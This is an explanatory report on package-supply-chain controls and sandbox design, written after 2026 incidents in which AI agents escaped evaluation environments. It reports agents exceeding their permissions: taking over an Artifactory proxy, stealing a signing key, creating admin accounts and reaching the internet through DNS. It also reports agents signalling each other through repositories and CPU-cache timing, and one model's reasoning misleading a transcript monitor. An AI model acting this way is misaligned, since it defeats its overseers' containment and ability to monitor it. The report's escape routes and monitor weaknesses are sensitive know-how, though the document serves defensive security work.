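The question about public exposure also works poorly for AI sandboxes. OpenAI's package server was on an internal network, so an ordinary assessment might have rated it unexposed. But the code most likely to attack it was running on the same network. An AI developer should treat any system that a sandbox can reach as exposed, even if the public can't reach it. The developer should also assume that an attacker can automate the steps of an attack, since the attacker may be an agent.

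With those two changes, the kernel flaw would have looked urgent by 4 July, whether or not it was in the KEV catalog. It had a public exploit and gave an attacker total control of the machine, and OpenAI was running code from models it had asked to attack software.

Scanners have a similar delay. Tenable released a check for the 27 July Artifactory flaws four days later, and on 3 August it marked them as having no known exploits. That label probably means nobody had published exploit code, since OpenAI had already announced that its models had exploited flaws in its package proxy. An operator who sorted the month's patches by that label would have ranked these too low.

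### What a patch leaves behind

A patch closes a route into a system, but it doesn't remove an attacker who has already used that route or revoke any credentials the attacker stole. Even if OpenAI had patched the Ruby flaw an hour after agents stole Artifactory's signing key, the key would still have worked when other agents found it on 19 July.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. They also began rebuilding the whole cluster of machines. OpenAI would also have to replace the 956 secrets that agents had read, including Artifactory's own master keys and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring.

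The one-year tokens that agents obtained without a login on 9 July raise the same problem. Closing the function that issued them would have prevented new ones, but the existing tokens could have stayed valid until July 2027. Deleting an account may not end access immediately either, since JFrog's August advisories include a flaw, CVE-2026-66376, that let a deleted user's credentials keep working for a short time.

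Gridinsoft's *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape* advises operators who confirm that an attacker controlled a machine to treat every credential on it as exposed and rebuild it from a trusted image. Operators should do the same after an attack through an unknown flaw, and they have to search further back in their records. When JFrog announced the token flaw, a customer could install the fix in an afternoon, but checking a month or more of records for unauthorised administrator accounts and tokens was harder.

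#### Preparing for flaws nobody has reported

An operator can still prepare for unknown flaws by reducing what an attacker can reach. If sandboxes need only Python packages, the server doesn't have to offer them its Ruby functions. JFrog reduced this exposure on 5 September by turning off remote plugin installation by default. Agents had used plugins to run commands on OpenAI's server. But plugins already on the server keep working after the upgrade, so a customer attacked before September would still need to look for them.

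Isolation limits the damage when prevention fails. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk model code. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that exploits a kernel flaw normally gains control of that machine, not the host. The agent would need another flaw to get out. Isolation isn't a guarantee, however, as OpenAI's agents found a way to control such a machine on 9 July.

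Detection matters most while the vendor doesn't yet know about the flaw. OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch, and using its own models to search for weaknesses before other agents find them. When a search finds a flaw, the operator should report it promptly, since the vendor can't protect other customers until it knows.

### JFrog's case for speed

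In a 5 August update to *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog calls remediation speed the leading factor in security and says OpenAI was running "a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event". The second claim, as written, is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline.

JFrog doesn't say which event it means. OpenAI's agents first used Artifactory to reach the internet on 26 May and took it over on 26 June, but both dates are far too early to fit JFrog's claim. The claim fits best if it counts from the outage late on 4 July, because the rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. But OpenAI describes blocking the vulnerable functions and restricting requests, and it reported the token flaw to JFrog only on 6 July. Two days later, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

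Repair time could also be measured from the alert of 19 July. OpenAI blocked the Ruby attack the next day, but it then removed Artifactory from the research environment instead of continuing with a patched version. JFrog released its public fix for that attack on 27 July. It made its claim on 5 August, a week before it released a fix for the image-cache flaw in the 7.161 series.

JFrog may have given OpenAI private patches, since the two companies worked together to test fixes. "Fully patched" could also mean only that OpenAI had installed every existing fix. That would be an achievement, but such a server can still have many flaws that nobody has reported, as OpenAI's did.

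The broader claim about speed is right for known flaws. Once an exploit is public, as with the kernel flaw, little matters more than how soon the operator installs the patch. The claim is wrong for the token flaw. OpenAI failed to notice the takeover for days, then repaired the server in hours, so detection mattered far more than any other factor.

JFrog also writes that vendors must react "immediately" and that a vendor who sits on a reported zero-day for weeks is giving attackers a gift. Its own record is mixed by that standard. Three weeks passed between OpenAI's report of the token flaw and the public advisory, although a fix may have been available sooner. That isn't slow for a product with so many supported versions, but it is far from immediate.

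### Patching at once or waiting

The attacks on keyv and LiteLLM, however, seem to be a reason to delay updates, because the projects that installed the newest versions fastest were the ones that got malware. Developers can protect themselves with a minimum release age, a setting that blocks package versions published too recently for anyone to have examined them. Waiting a few days would have kept out most of those malicious releases, but it would also delay genuine security fixes.

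A seven-day wait for every release conflicts with a three-day deadline, but the conflict matters less often than one might expect. If OpenAI had received a kernel update on 4 July and waited a week to install it, the delay would have done no harm, because 11 July was still eight days before agents attacked. With CVE-2026-82329, a week's delay would be reckless on a server that hostile code can reach, because any agent in any sandbox might be able to become an administrator.

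The sensible rule is to wait by default and make exceptions for security fixes. These exceptions need care because an attacker who has hijacked a package can describe the malicious release as an urgent fix. An operator should confirm the fix through a source the attacker is unlikely to control, such as a public CVE record or a separate announcement from the maintainers. A coding agent shouldn't be able to approve an exception on its own, since it may trust false claims in the release notes.

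Unlike ordinary packages, package servers and kernels usually come from a single vendor with its own release process, and operators mostly delay upgrades because they fear that something will stop working. JFrog's release notes show that this fear is reasonable. The security release of 27 July could make some Terraform repositories reject legitimate addresses until an administrator changed a setting. On 8 September, JFrog fixed a bug that had prevented some users who stayed logged in from uploading files. The bug may have been a side effect of an August security fix for the same login feature, though JFrog doesn't say so.

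An operator can test an upgrade on a copy of the server for a few hours, which will catch many such problems without leaving the real server exposed for a week. If even a few hours is too long, the operator can disable the vulnerable function first and upgrade afterwards. Some builds may fail in the meantime, but failed builds are usually easier to fix than a stolen signing key.

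## Which package controls would have stopped these attacks

No package control would have stopped every attack described so far, and none would have kept OpenAI's agents from reaching the internet through Artifactory. Waiting a short time before installing any new release offers the most protection against hijacked releases for the effort required. Signed statements of a package's origin offer limited protection, because attackers who control a build pipeline can obtain them too.

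The table compares eight controls with six cases. It assumes the best case, in which everyone involved had set up the control and installers enforced it. "Stops" means the attack would have failed. "Limits" means the control would have protected only some people, or that the attackers already had a way around it. ChainDrop represents the npm worms. For container images, a digest serves as the lockfile.

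The last two controls concern how developers build software. A build is reproducible if independent builds of the same source give identical files. It is hermetic if it uses only inputs declared in advance and has no network access.

| Control | Proxy misuse | Swapped image | Unclaimed name | npm worm | Cline | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with hashes, or digest | Does nothing | Stops | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
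| Blocked install scripts | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits | Limits | Stops | Does nothing |
| Minimum release age | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits | Limits | Stops | Stops |
| Private names bound to one registry | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Trusted publishing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits | Limits | Limits |
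| Provenance attestation | Does nothing | Stops | Does nothing | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Reproducible builds | Does nothing | Stops | Does nothing | Limits | Stops | Stops |
| Hermetic builds | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits | Limits | Limits |

The proxy column has the same entry in every row because the agents attacked the server itself. They sent requests to Artifactory that it should have refused, and package controls don't examine those requests. The agents would still have got out even if every package on the server had been genuine, signed and years old.

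An attacker who controls the proxy can also weaken some of these controls for everyone else. An installer gets a release's age from the server that lists it, so the attacker could presumably make a new release look old. Checking a package against a hash that the project recorded earlier still works.

### Lockfiles and private names

Projects that had locked LiteLLM or keyv before the attacks stayed on safe versions. A lockfile doesn't help with a first install or an update, when there is no earlier hash to compare against. Many Cline users probably had no lockfile, since people usually install command-line tools outside any project.

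A dependency without a fixed version is risky even if someone has reviewed the code that uses it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which SafeDep researchers used a skill, a bundle of instructions and scripts for an AI agent. The skill's script named a dependency but no version. At the time of review, the dependency was harmless or didn't exist yet, so reviewers had no malicious code to find. An attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the next run would install it without any change to the skill. Pinning the dependency to a fixed version would have prevented this with almost no effort.

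Locking can also expose an unclaimed package name like the one Mythos 5 registered. If someone writing setup instructions tries to lock the listed packages, the missing one causes an error, and the writer can correct the instructions. This works only until a stranger claims the name.

If a private package name is bound to one registry, the installer looks for it only there. On npm, a company can publish its internal packages under a prefix called a scope, such as `@mycorp`, and map that scope to its own registry. npm's *Config* also advises companies to own their scope on the public registry so nobody else can publish under it. This protects a new laptop or sandbox that lacks the company's settings. By default, uv, a newer Python package manager, stops at the first registry that has the name, whereas pip compares the packages from all registries.

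This control would have stopped the PyTorch attack of 2022. It would not have helped in the six cases here because none of them involved a public package with the same name as a private one.

### Install scripts

npm 12 blocks a dependency's install scripts until the project approves them. pnpm, another package manager for JavaScript, has done this since January 2025, according to Robert, in *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code shipped by any*. npm's block also covers packages that have no install script but contain code for npm to compile, as GitHub explained before the release.

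When a developer approves a package's script, npm by default records the approval for that exact version. If an attacker later hijacks the package and releases a new version, its script needs a new approval. A developer who approves packages by name alone loses this protection.

npm 12's block on install scripts would have stopped the unauthorized release of Cline, whose only harmful change was an added install script, but npm 12 came out almost five months too late. The block would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack, because the attackers put their code in the library and in a Python startup file. ChainDrop could also start from settings in an infected code repository, without anyone installing a package.

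Python has no exact equivalent of npm's install scripts, but building a source package can also run the publisher's code. A developer can set pip to refuse source packages, though packages available only in that form will then fail to install. The table rates this control only as "limits" for the unclaimed name because it isn't clear whether Mythos 5's package depended on code that runs during installation.

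### Defaults in late 2026

Most developers never change their package manager's settings, so the defaults decide how many people a control protects.

| | npm 12 | pnpm 11 | pip 26.2 | uv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code from dependencies during install | Blocked until approved | Blocked until approved | Can run when building a source package | Can run when building a source package |
| Minimum release age | None | 1 day, with automatic exceptions | None | None |
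| Lockfile | Created automatically | Created automatically | Optional, and support is experimental | Created automatically for projects |

npm 12 also refuses dependencies from Git repositories and arbitrary web addresses unless the user allows them. pnpm blocks such sources for indirect dependencies.

pnpm's one-day wait is weaker than it sounds. Its built-in setting runs in what pnpm calls loose mode. If it ends up choosing a version that is less than a day old, it adds that version to a list of exceptions and continues the install. An operator who wants a firm block has to change the settings.

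pip gained a filter by upload date in version 26.0, according to PyPA's *Announcement* (2026), from the group that maintains pip. At first the user had to give a fixed date. Version 26.1 accepts a relative limit such as four days, and InfoQ (2026) reports that it can also install from Python's new standard lockfile. In PyPA's *Announcement* of version 26.2, the date filter extends to those lockfiles as well. uv has offered relative limits for longer but leaves them off. A proposal to give it a three-day default appears as closed on a page from CodSpeed, a performance-testing service.

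Even a one-day default delay causes some trouble. Recent versions of pnpm and Yarn, a similar tool, wait about a day before installing a newly published package. JFrog has a support article for Artifactory customers whose new npm packages suddenly won't install. It explains the delay and how to turn it off.

### What a waiting period buys

A minimum release age works if somebody finds the malicious release and the registry removes it before the wait ends. For well-known packages, detection and removal usually take hours. The malicious releases of keyv, LiteLLM and Cline were each available for about eight hours or less, so a one-day wait would have blocked all three.

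GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* gives similar examples. In September 2025, an attacker hijacked `chalk`, `debug` and about a dozen other npm packages, and the malicious versions stayed available for roughly two hours. Google Cloud reports that the hijacked versions of `axios` were available for less than three hours, but it still had to help affected customers in at least 13 countries.

Longer waits catch some slower cases. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week. A seven-day wait would have stopped about 80% of them. Ten is a small sample, and adding one long-lived attack would lower the figure to 73%. Most of the benefit seems to come on the first day, while the rest of the week mainly guards against slow reports and removals.

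These figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because they include only attacks that somebody noticed and not backdoors still hidden in popular packages. GitHub says a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or compromised build systems. That seems too pessimistic for build systems. LiteLLM's attackers apparently got in through its pipeline, but their releases were gone within three hours.

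Cooldowns also delay bug fixes and security patches, according to insanitybit (2025), who doubts in *On dependency cooldowns* that cooldowns are effective. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, now waits three days by default but still proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). npm does not exempt security fixes. If its age limit blocks one, npm keeps the vulnerable version, displays a warning and exits with an error until the user exempts the package.

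#### Exceptions and proxies

Companies usually exempt their own packages so that staff don't have to wait a week for a colleague's change. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* (2026) describes how the company introduced a one-week wait across its Python projects. Semgrep exempted the whole registry that holds its internal packages, but warns others to be careful about doing the same if their private registry also mirrors public packages.

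In AI development, a single package proxy often supplies both public and private packages, so exempting the proxy from the waiting period would switch off the wait for every public package that comes through it. Some registries also don't report upload times, so the installer can't calculate a release's age and the operator needs another exception.

Semgrep used Claude to make many of these changes and found that the model's knowledge of cooldown settings was often out of date. Semgrep now points the model to the current documentation. An operator who asks a coding agent to configure a cooldown should check that the setting takes effect.

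#### How many projects wait

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, ten months after the feature became generally available, 135 of them (9.2%) had set a cooldown. Seven days was by far the most common choice. The count excludes one further project whose four-day cooldown had no effect because the setting's name was written incorrectly.

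Projects that adopted the feature had a median of 360 contributors, compared with 179 for other projects. At least 43 of the 135 adopters had acted on a warning from a security linter, a program that checks settings for mistakes. None dropped the feature permanently, but some removed it temporarily when it stopped Dependabot from working.

These figures describe projects that had to set a cooldown themselves. Dependabot's three-day default began in July, so many more projects now wait, at least for updates that Dependabot proposes. The study also measured projects' settings, not whether those settings prevented infections. The evidence that waiting works comes from checking whether the malicious releases in past attacks would have been removed before a cooldown ended.

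#### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

A waiting period seems to rely on other people installing a new release first. If everyone waited three days, a malicious release might go unnoticed for three days and then reach them all.

But security companies download and test new releases automatically, without waiting for users. Anderson (2026) reports that one of them, Socket, flagged the malicious dependency in axios within six minutes. The package that Mythos 5 published is even better evidence that detection doesn't depend on users, because PyPI removed it quickly although probably only security scanners had installed it. Maintainers may also notice a release they didn't make, even if no one has installed it.

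Users still find some malware that scanners miss. An engineer whose laptop froze discovered the LiteLLM attack, but only because the malware had a bug. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* warns that patient attackers may delay running their code until the waiting period has passed, and that scanners catch only what their rules describe. The February 2026 worm already delayed its second stage by days on ordinary machines.

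The objection would be stronger if everyone waited, but npm, pip and uv still install new releases immediately by default. And if nobody detects a malicious release before the wait ends, users are roughly as exposed as they would have been without the wait.

### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing uses short-lived credentials, so Cline's staff would have had no permanent token to overlook, and ChainDrop would have had none to copy from a developer's laptop. The control is rated only "limits" because anyone who can run code inside the trusted pipeline can use its credential before it expires. The attackers in the Cline and LiteLLM cases probably had that access.

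npm has made the change easier for maintainers with many packages. Since February 2026 they have been able to set up trusted publishing for all of them with one command, according to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026). Robert notes that it works only with a few large build services, so maintainers who use others must keep their tokens.

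GitHub expects that, from around January 2027, tokens that skip two-factor authentication will no longer be able to publish directly. They will still be able to stage a release, which becomes public only after a person approves it with two-factor authentication. This should stop a worm from spreading as ChainDrop did, unless maintainers approve releases without checking them.

A maintainer can require the same approval step for releases from a trusted pipeline. This might have stopped the attack on keyv, because the warning from the maintainer's account came before the malicious release.

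### A provenance check, step by step

npm's provenance attestations follow the SLSA specification and use Sigstore, a public signing service. For a package built on GitHub, the process goes roughly like this:

1. GitHub gives the running job an identity token, a short-lived signed statement of which repository and pipeline the job belongs to.
2. The job shows this token to Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate linking a temporary signing key to that repository and pipeline.
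3. The job signs a statement that contains the package's hash and names the repository, the pipeline and the build platform. Sigstore records the signature in a public log.
4. npm stores the signed statement alongside the package.

The signature therefore comes from the pipeline, and GitHub and Sigstore vouch for the pipeline's identity. No person signs that the code is safe.

A verifier first computes the hash of the downloaded package and compares it with the hash in the statement. It then checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. Finally, it should compare the repository and pipeline with the expected ones, because an attacker can get a valid attestation for a package built from the attacker's repository. npm runs the cryptographic checks through a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, not during an ordinary install.

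#### TanStack's valid attestations

On 11 May 2026, the worm later called Mini Shai-Hulud got into 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Using the account of the attack by SLSA, a verifier's checks on one of the malicious releases would have gone as follows:

| Check | What the verifier would find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the package match the signed hash? | Yes | Passes |
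| Are the signature and certificate valid? | Yes | Passes |
| Is this the expected build platform? | A build machine hosted by GitHub | Passes |
| Is this the expected repository? | `TanStack/router` | Passes |
| Is this the expected pipeline? | `release.yml` on the main branch | Passes |
| Did the pipeline run succeed? | No, it ended in failure | Standard tools don't check |

Every fact in the attestation was true. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated job ran it with the project's permissions before anyone had accepted it. The job put tampered files in a cache that the release pipeline also used. When the genuine release pipeline loaded those files, the attackers' code ran inside it, took the release job's identity token, and used the token to sign and publish the malicious packages.

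The control in the last row could have exposed the attack. TanStack's tests caught a problem and the run failed, but the attackers' code had already published the packages. According to SLSA, an alert for releases from failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes. More careful attackers could avoid that alert by letting the tests pass.

#### Did the attestations meet a higher standard?

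Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* calls this the first npm worm with valid attestations at SLSA's Build Level 3. The SLSA project rejects that description and rates npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, which requires a hosted build platform and authenticated provenance. Level 3 also requires isolation that prevents one build from tampering with another's cache and prevents code inside a build from reaching the signing secrets.

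SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the distinction is sound. The attack depended on a shared cache and an exposed identity token, and Level 3 rules out both. GitHub users can reach Level 3 by running their builds through a shared pipeline definition that individual projects don't control, but they then have to trust whoever maintains it.

SLSA Level 3 wouldn't have stopped the keyv attack, because the attacker changed the source through the maintainer's account and the pipeline built that source correctly. SLSA's newer rules for source code add a record of whether a change went through the required review. An installer could then reject a release containing unreviewed changes, though a project with only one maintainer has nobody to do the review.

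Attestations are more useful when the attacker has a stolen token but no access to the pipeline, as with most of the packages that ChainDrop infected. pnpm has a policy that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier releases had. Such a policy would probably have blocked these infected releases if the packages' earlier releases had carried attestations. Requiring an attestation from CyberGym's own pipeline would also have stopped the swapped container image, because the agents had no access to that pipeline.

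### Building the package again

Reproducible builds let an independent group, which SLSA calls a rebuilder, check a published package by building the same source on its own machines and comparing the results. If the original pipeline used a tampered cache, the two files will differ. Users can also install the rebuilder's copy instead.

Rebuilding each package from its public source and comparing the result with the published release would have worked well for Cline and LiteLLM. In both cases somebody uploaded a release that didn't match the project's public source, so no rebuilder could have reproduced it. This check would have failed for keyv and for the package that Mythos 5 wrote, because their source contained the malware and every honest rebuild would have contained it too.

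The three "stops" in this row depend on the table's generous assumption more than any others. Somebody has to rebuild each release, and installers have to refuse releases that nobody has reproduced, which none of the four package managers does by default. Many builds also aren't reproducible without extra work. For example, a build that writes the current time into a file produces a different hash on every run.

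Hermetic builds make reproducible builds easier, since two builders can get the same result only if they start from the same inputs. They also remove some of the ways attackers can get into a pipeline. Cline's nightly build loaded cache files that another job could change, and a hermetic build would have rejected files whose hashes nobody had declared. LiteLLM's pipeline installed whatever version of Trivy was newest. A hermetic pipeline would have pinned one version, and without a network connection the scanner couldn't have sent the publishing tokens anywhere.

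Both entries in the table are still "limits". Publishing needs a network connection, so at least that step has to happen outside the hermetic build, where an attacker may find another way to get the token. A declared input can also be malicious, as the newest version of Trivy was on the evening of 19 March.

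## Running a capable model's code without trusting the package service

Package controls don't stop a model from attacking the package server itself, so an operator who runs code from a capable model should assume that the model may find an unknown flaw in anything it can reach. After the July incident, JFrog similarly told customers to assume that agents will find and use any resource within reach.

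Under this assumption, the operator has to consider what an agent could do after taking over a service, even one that is well made and fully patched. If the agent could then reach the internet, it shouldn't have access to the service at all.

### Two hundred packages and no package server

Suppose a company plans 10,000 runs to test a model on programming tasks that need 200 Python packages, including indirect dependencies. If every run installed all 200 through a live proxy, untrusted code would send that proxy at least 2 million requests. The company can avoid all of these requests by collecting the packages beforehand.

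An engineer downloads the packages on a separate machine that has internet access but never runs the model's code. She works out the full list of dependencies, leaves out releases less than a week old, scans the rest and records a hash for each file. She also builds any source packages on this machine, which holds no valuable credentials, and wipes it afterwards. These checks keep out most hijacked releases and reveal any package names on the list that nobody has published. The main drawback is the time this takes her, and she has to repeat the work when the tasks need newer versions.

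She then freezes the packages into a snapshot, a fixed set of files with a single digest, which each run receives as a read-only disk. The host machine has to enforce the read-only rule, because a model that becomes administrator inside its sandbox can change file permissions there. A run that needs to alter a package works on a private copy. The snapshot prevents cache poisoning like that of 9 July, and agents can't use it to leave messages for one another. The packages get older, but known flaws in them matter less here than on a public server, since the model can already run any code inside its sandbox.

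With the snapshot in place, the run doesn't need a package proxy. Removing the proxy protects against SSRF, the faulty token function, the unsafe handling of Ruby packages, and any similar undiscovered flaws. This step probably gives the most protection for the effort. But a task that needs a package outside the snapshot will fail, so the engineer should do a few sample runs and add any missing packages.

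The model's code runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which keeps an exploit like the one on 19 July from reaching the host. Each microVM needs memory for its kernel and usually starts more slowly than a container. If each one needed an extra 100 MB, for example, 1,000 simultaneous runs would need about 100 GB more.

Most runs in this design need no credentials inside the microVM. The program that passes the model's commands to the sandbox can run outside it and hold the key for calling the model. A run that has to log in somewhere gets its own credential, so staff can revoke it without disturbing other runs. The credential allows only the necessary actions and expires when the run ends. The company has to operate a service that issues these credentials and keep that service out of the sandbox's reach too.

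Two separate sets of network rules block all traffic from the microVM. The host enforces one, for example by giving the microVM no network device. A firewall elsewhere enforces the other and also covers the host, so an agent that escapes the microVM still has no route to the internet. The workload must not be able to change either set, even if it gains control of an administrator account. After agents took over OpenAI's cluster in July, they created public load balancers, which route internet traffic to internal machines. OpenAI says this may have exposed some of its internal infrastructure to the internet. Having two sets of rules makes ordinary network faults harder to diagnose.

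When the run ends, the company copies out the results and logs, then destroys the microVM, its disk and its credentials. This prevents later agents from finding anything like the signing key left behind in July. Runs take longer because they can't reuse compiled files from earlier ones. The company should, however, keep the disks from suspicious runs so that investigators can examine them.

This design also limits the damage if one of the 200 packages is malicious and the checks miss it. The package could falsify test results, but it would have few or no credentials to steal and no way to send them out.

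### Two controls with the same weakness

Suppose each of two sets of network rules has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that agents will find during the tests. The chance that both fail is the chance that one fails times the chance that the other fails given that the first has. If the failures are independent, that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the two sets always fail together because they depend on the same service, it is 0.1 × 1, or 10%, and the second set adds no protection.

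Many real controls are only partly independent. If two controls each fail 10% of the time and a shared service accounts for half of each control's failures, both fail at once slightly more than 5% of the time. Adding a third control that relies on the same service barely lowers that figure, while three fully independent controls would all fail at once only 0.1% of the time.

OpenAI's environment in July was close to the worst case. The sandbox and the outbound network controls both made an exception for Artifactory, so one flaw in Artifactory was enough to get past both.

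An operator can look for such weaknesses by listing, for each service, every control that would fail if an agent took over that service. Two firewalls that share an administrator account, for example, may count as only one control.

### What the companies had changed by the end of August

OpenAI lists its measures under the heading "Changes made", although several were unfinished when it published the list on 26 August. Anthropic described its changes five days later. The table separates the main measures already in place from those the companies had only announced or begun.

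| Company | Measure | Status at the end of August |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removing Artifactory from the research container service | Completed |
| OpenAI | Requiring microVMs in that service | In force |
| OpenAI | Limiting high-risk work to a cached internet service | In force |
| OpenAI | Tripwires | Being added |
| OpenAI | Company-wide tools for stopping evaluations | In development |
| Anthropic | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal cyber sandboxes | Completed |
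| Anthropic | A live monitor that blocks escape attempts and ends the task | In use for internal cyber evaluations |
| Anthropic | Fixing sandbox misconfigurations found in a review | Under way |
| Anthropic | An updated monitor for some high-risk training environments | Planned, with those environments still paused |
| Anthropic | Rules for outside testers | In force for external cyber evaluations |

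OpenAI made its largest changes soon after 20 July. It required microVMs and at first denied all outbound network access, then later allowed some research to use live web pages, case by case. In an August post, OpenAI said meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's API, and API keys must stay outside the sandbox. Testers must check this configuration before every evaluation.

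They should also have the model try to escape before the real test starts, under close supervision and without internet access, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. Each task must be solvable. The prompt must state which targets and actions the test covers, and a monitor with the same information must end any run that goes beyond them. Anthropic wants boundaries phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that the model has no access may be false.

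The two companies were fixing different problems. Checking the configuration before each run would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, in which somebody had left the internet connection open. It would not have prevented OpenAI's, because the proxy was connected to the internet on purpose. OpenAI's microVMs would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents.

### The escape of 20 September

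OpenAI's new environment failed less than four weeks after the company described it. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only an offline copy of the web. When its search tool returned unrelated results, the agent looked for other ways to search and found that the environment's DNS resolver could reach the public internet.

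DNS translates web names into addresses. Each lookup can carry a little text to an outside server and bring some back, so an open resolver can let data out even when a proxy blocks ordinary web traffic. The agent used this route to send questions to a public chatbot, including four about ways to get wider access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Configuring the resolver to answer only for approved internal names closes the route.

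In August, OpenAI had said that two separate layers of network isolation protected its high-risk workloads. Either those layers didn't cover this run, or both let the DNS traffic through. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers.

Monitoring worked better than the network rules. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, judges that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. This criticism is fair, though the outcome was much less serious than in July. The agent had only a slow, narrow connection, and OpenAI stopped the run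 the same day, whereas in July it took more than a week to discover the escape.

### What OpenAI's own attackers found

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents attack its research environment. It had already cut many of the environment's outside connections, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. The agents gained limited internet access through flaws in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

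This is the best evidence for the pessimistic assumption. An operator could remove the package proxy and still leave a logging server in much the same position, between untrusted code and the internet. In the 200-package design, the host should collect logs from the microVM, so that the model's code never contacts a logging service directly, and should treat those logs as untrusted data.

The attacking agents also escaped from virtual machines. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, relaying a report from The Verge, says that even agents that stayed inside separate virtual machines could exchange data through the timing of a shared processor cache. OpenAI added checks for this to its monitoring. An operator who needs to keep two groups of runs apart can also put them on separate physical machines, though this leaves some hardware idle.

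One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. Users who installed every release promptly would still have had the flaw.

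OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that monitors would notice. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier pilot review and had not verified the company's repairs.

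By 23 October, OpenAI had removed live internet access for all its frontier models during training. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it has also reserved computing power to attack its own defences continuously, and it now uses the results to help decide whether training is safe enough to proceed. About two weeks earlier, Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet.

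### Somebody has to be able to stop the run

The snapshot design makes monitoring easier. No legitimate run needs the network, so a single attempt to use it justifies an alarm, whereas staff monitoring a live proxy have to find a few hostile requests among 2 million ordinary ones. The operator can also add a tripwire, such as a false credential that no task needs, and treat any use of it as another clear signal.

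An alert helps only if it stops the run or reaches someone with the authority to stop it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the run continue. In August the company set a stricter rule that teams should pause the activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September run continued for about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Business Standard reports that when the automatic shutdown failed, there was confusion about whether to stop the run.

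Anthropic acted faster on 23 July, when it stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found transcripts suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet, before it had identified any of the incidents. The incidents were already over, so this protected nobody in those cases, but it shows that staff could stop the tests on incomplete evidence.

The safest default is to end the run unless someone decides to continue it. In August, OpenAI was still building a way to end evaluations automatically when staff didn't respond to an alert. Such a system will stop some harmless runs. If 1% of the 10,000 runs set off a false alarm, the company would have to repeat 100 of them, which is a small loss. Halting a large training run by mistake is a much larger loss, so the operator should also be able to stop one sandbox and leave the rest running.

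Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents and found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but Mythos 5's written reasoning misled a monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards. Written reasoning can't mislead an alarm that responds only to network traffic.

### The case for live packages

Some agents need current packages. A coding agent updating a customer's project can't rely on a snapshot from last month. But customers normally use a released model with its safeguards switched on.

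OpenAI says that training and most testing don't need the internet. It now gives its models a large collection of stored and indexed web pages, and a company can similarly give its models a stored snapshot of packages. If a test measures how well an agent chooses between package versions, the snapshot can include several versions of each package.

If a run needs a package that the snapshot lacks, it can log the name, and an engineer can add the package to the next snapshot after checking for slopsquatting. Letting code request packages during the run would be more convenient, but would require operating another service that accepts requests from untrusted code.

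A few tests may still need a live connection. Anthropic decides these case by case, considering whether it can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds the permitted scope. That seems reasonable, though OpenAI's experience in September suggests that operators should test the shutdown before relying on it.

### Isolation and realism

Isolation can make a test less informative if the model recognises its surroundings as artificial, especially when the test is of whether the model respects limits. For a test of programming skill, it matters little whether a package comes from PyPI or from a disk.

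An offline copy of a service can also make an environment less secure if it works poorly, because the agent then has more reason to look elsewhere. The agent in the September incident started testing its network access after its search tool failed to give useful results.

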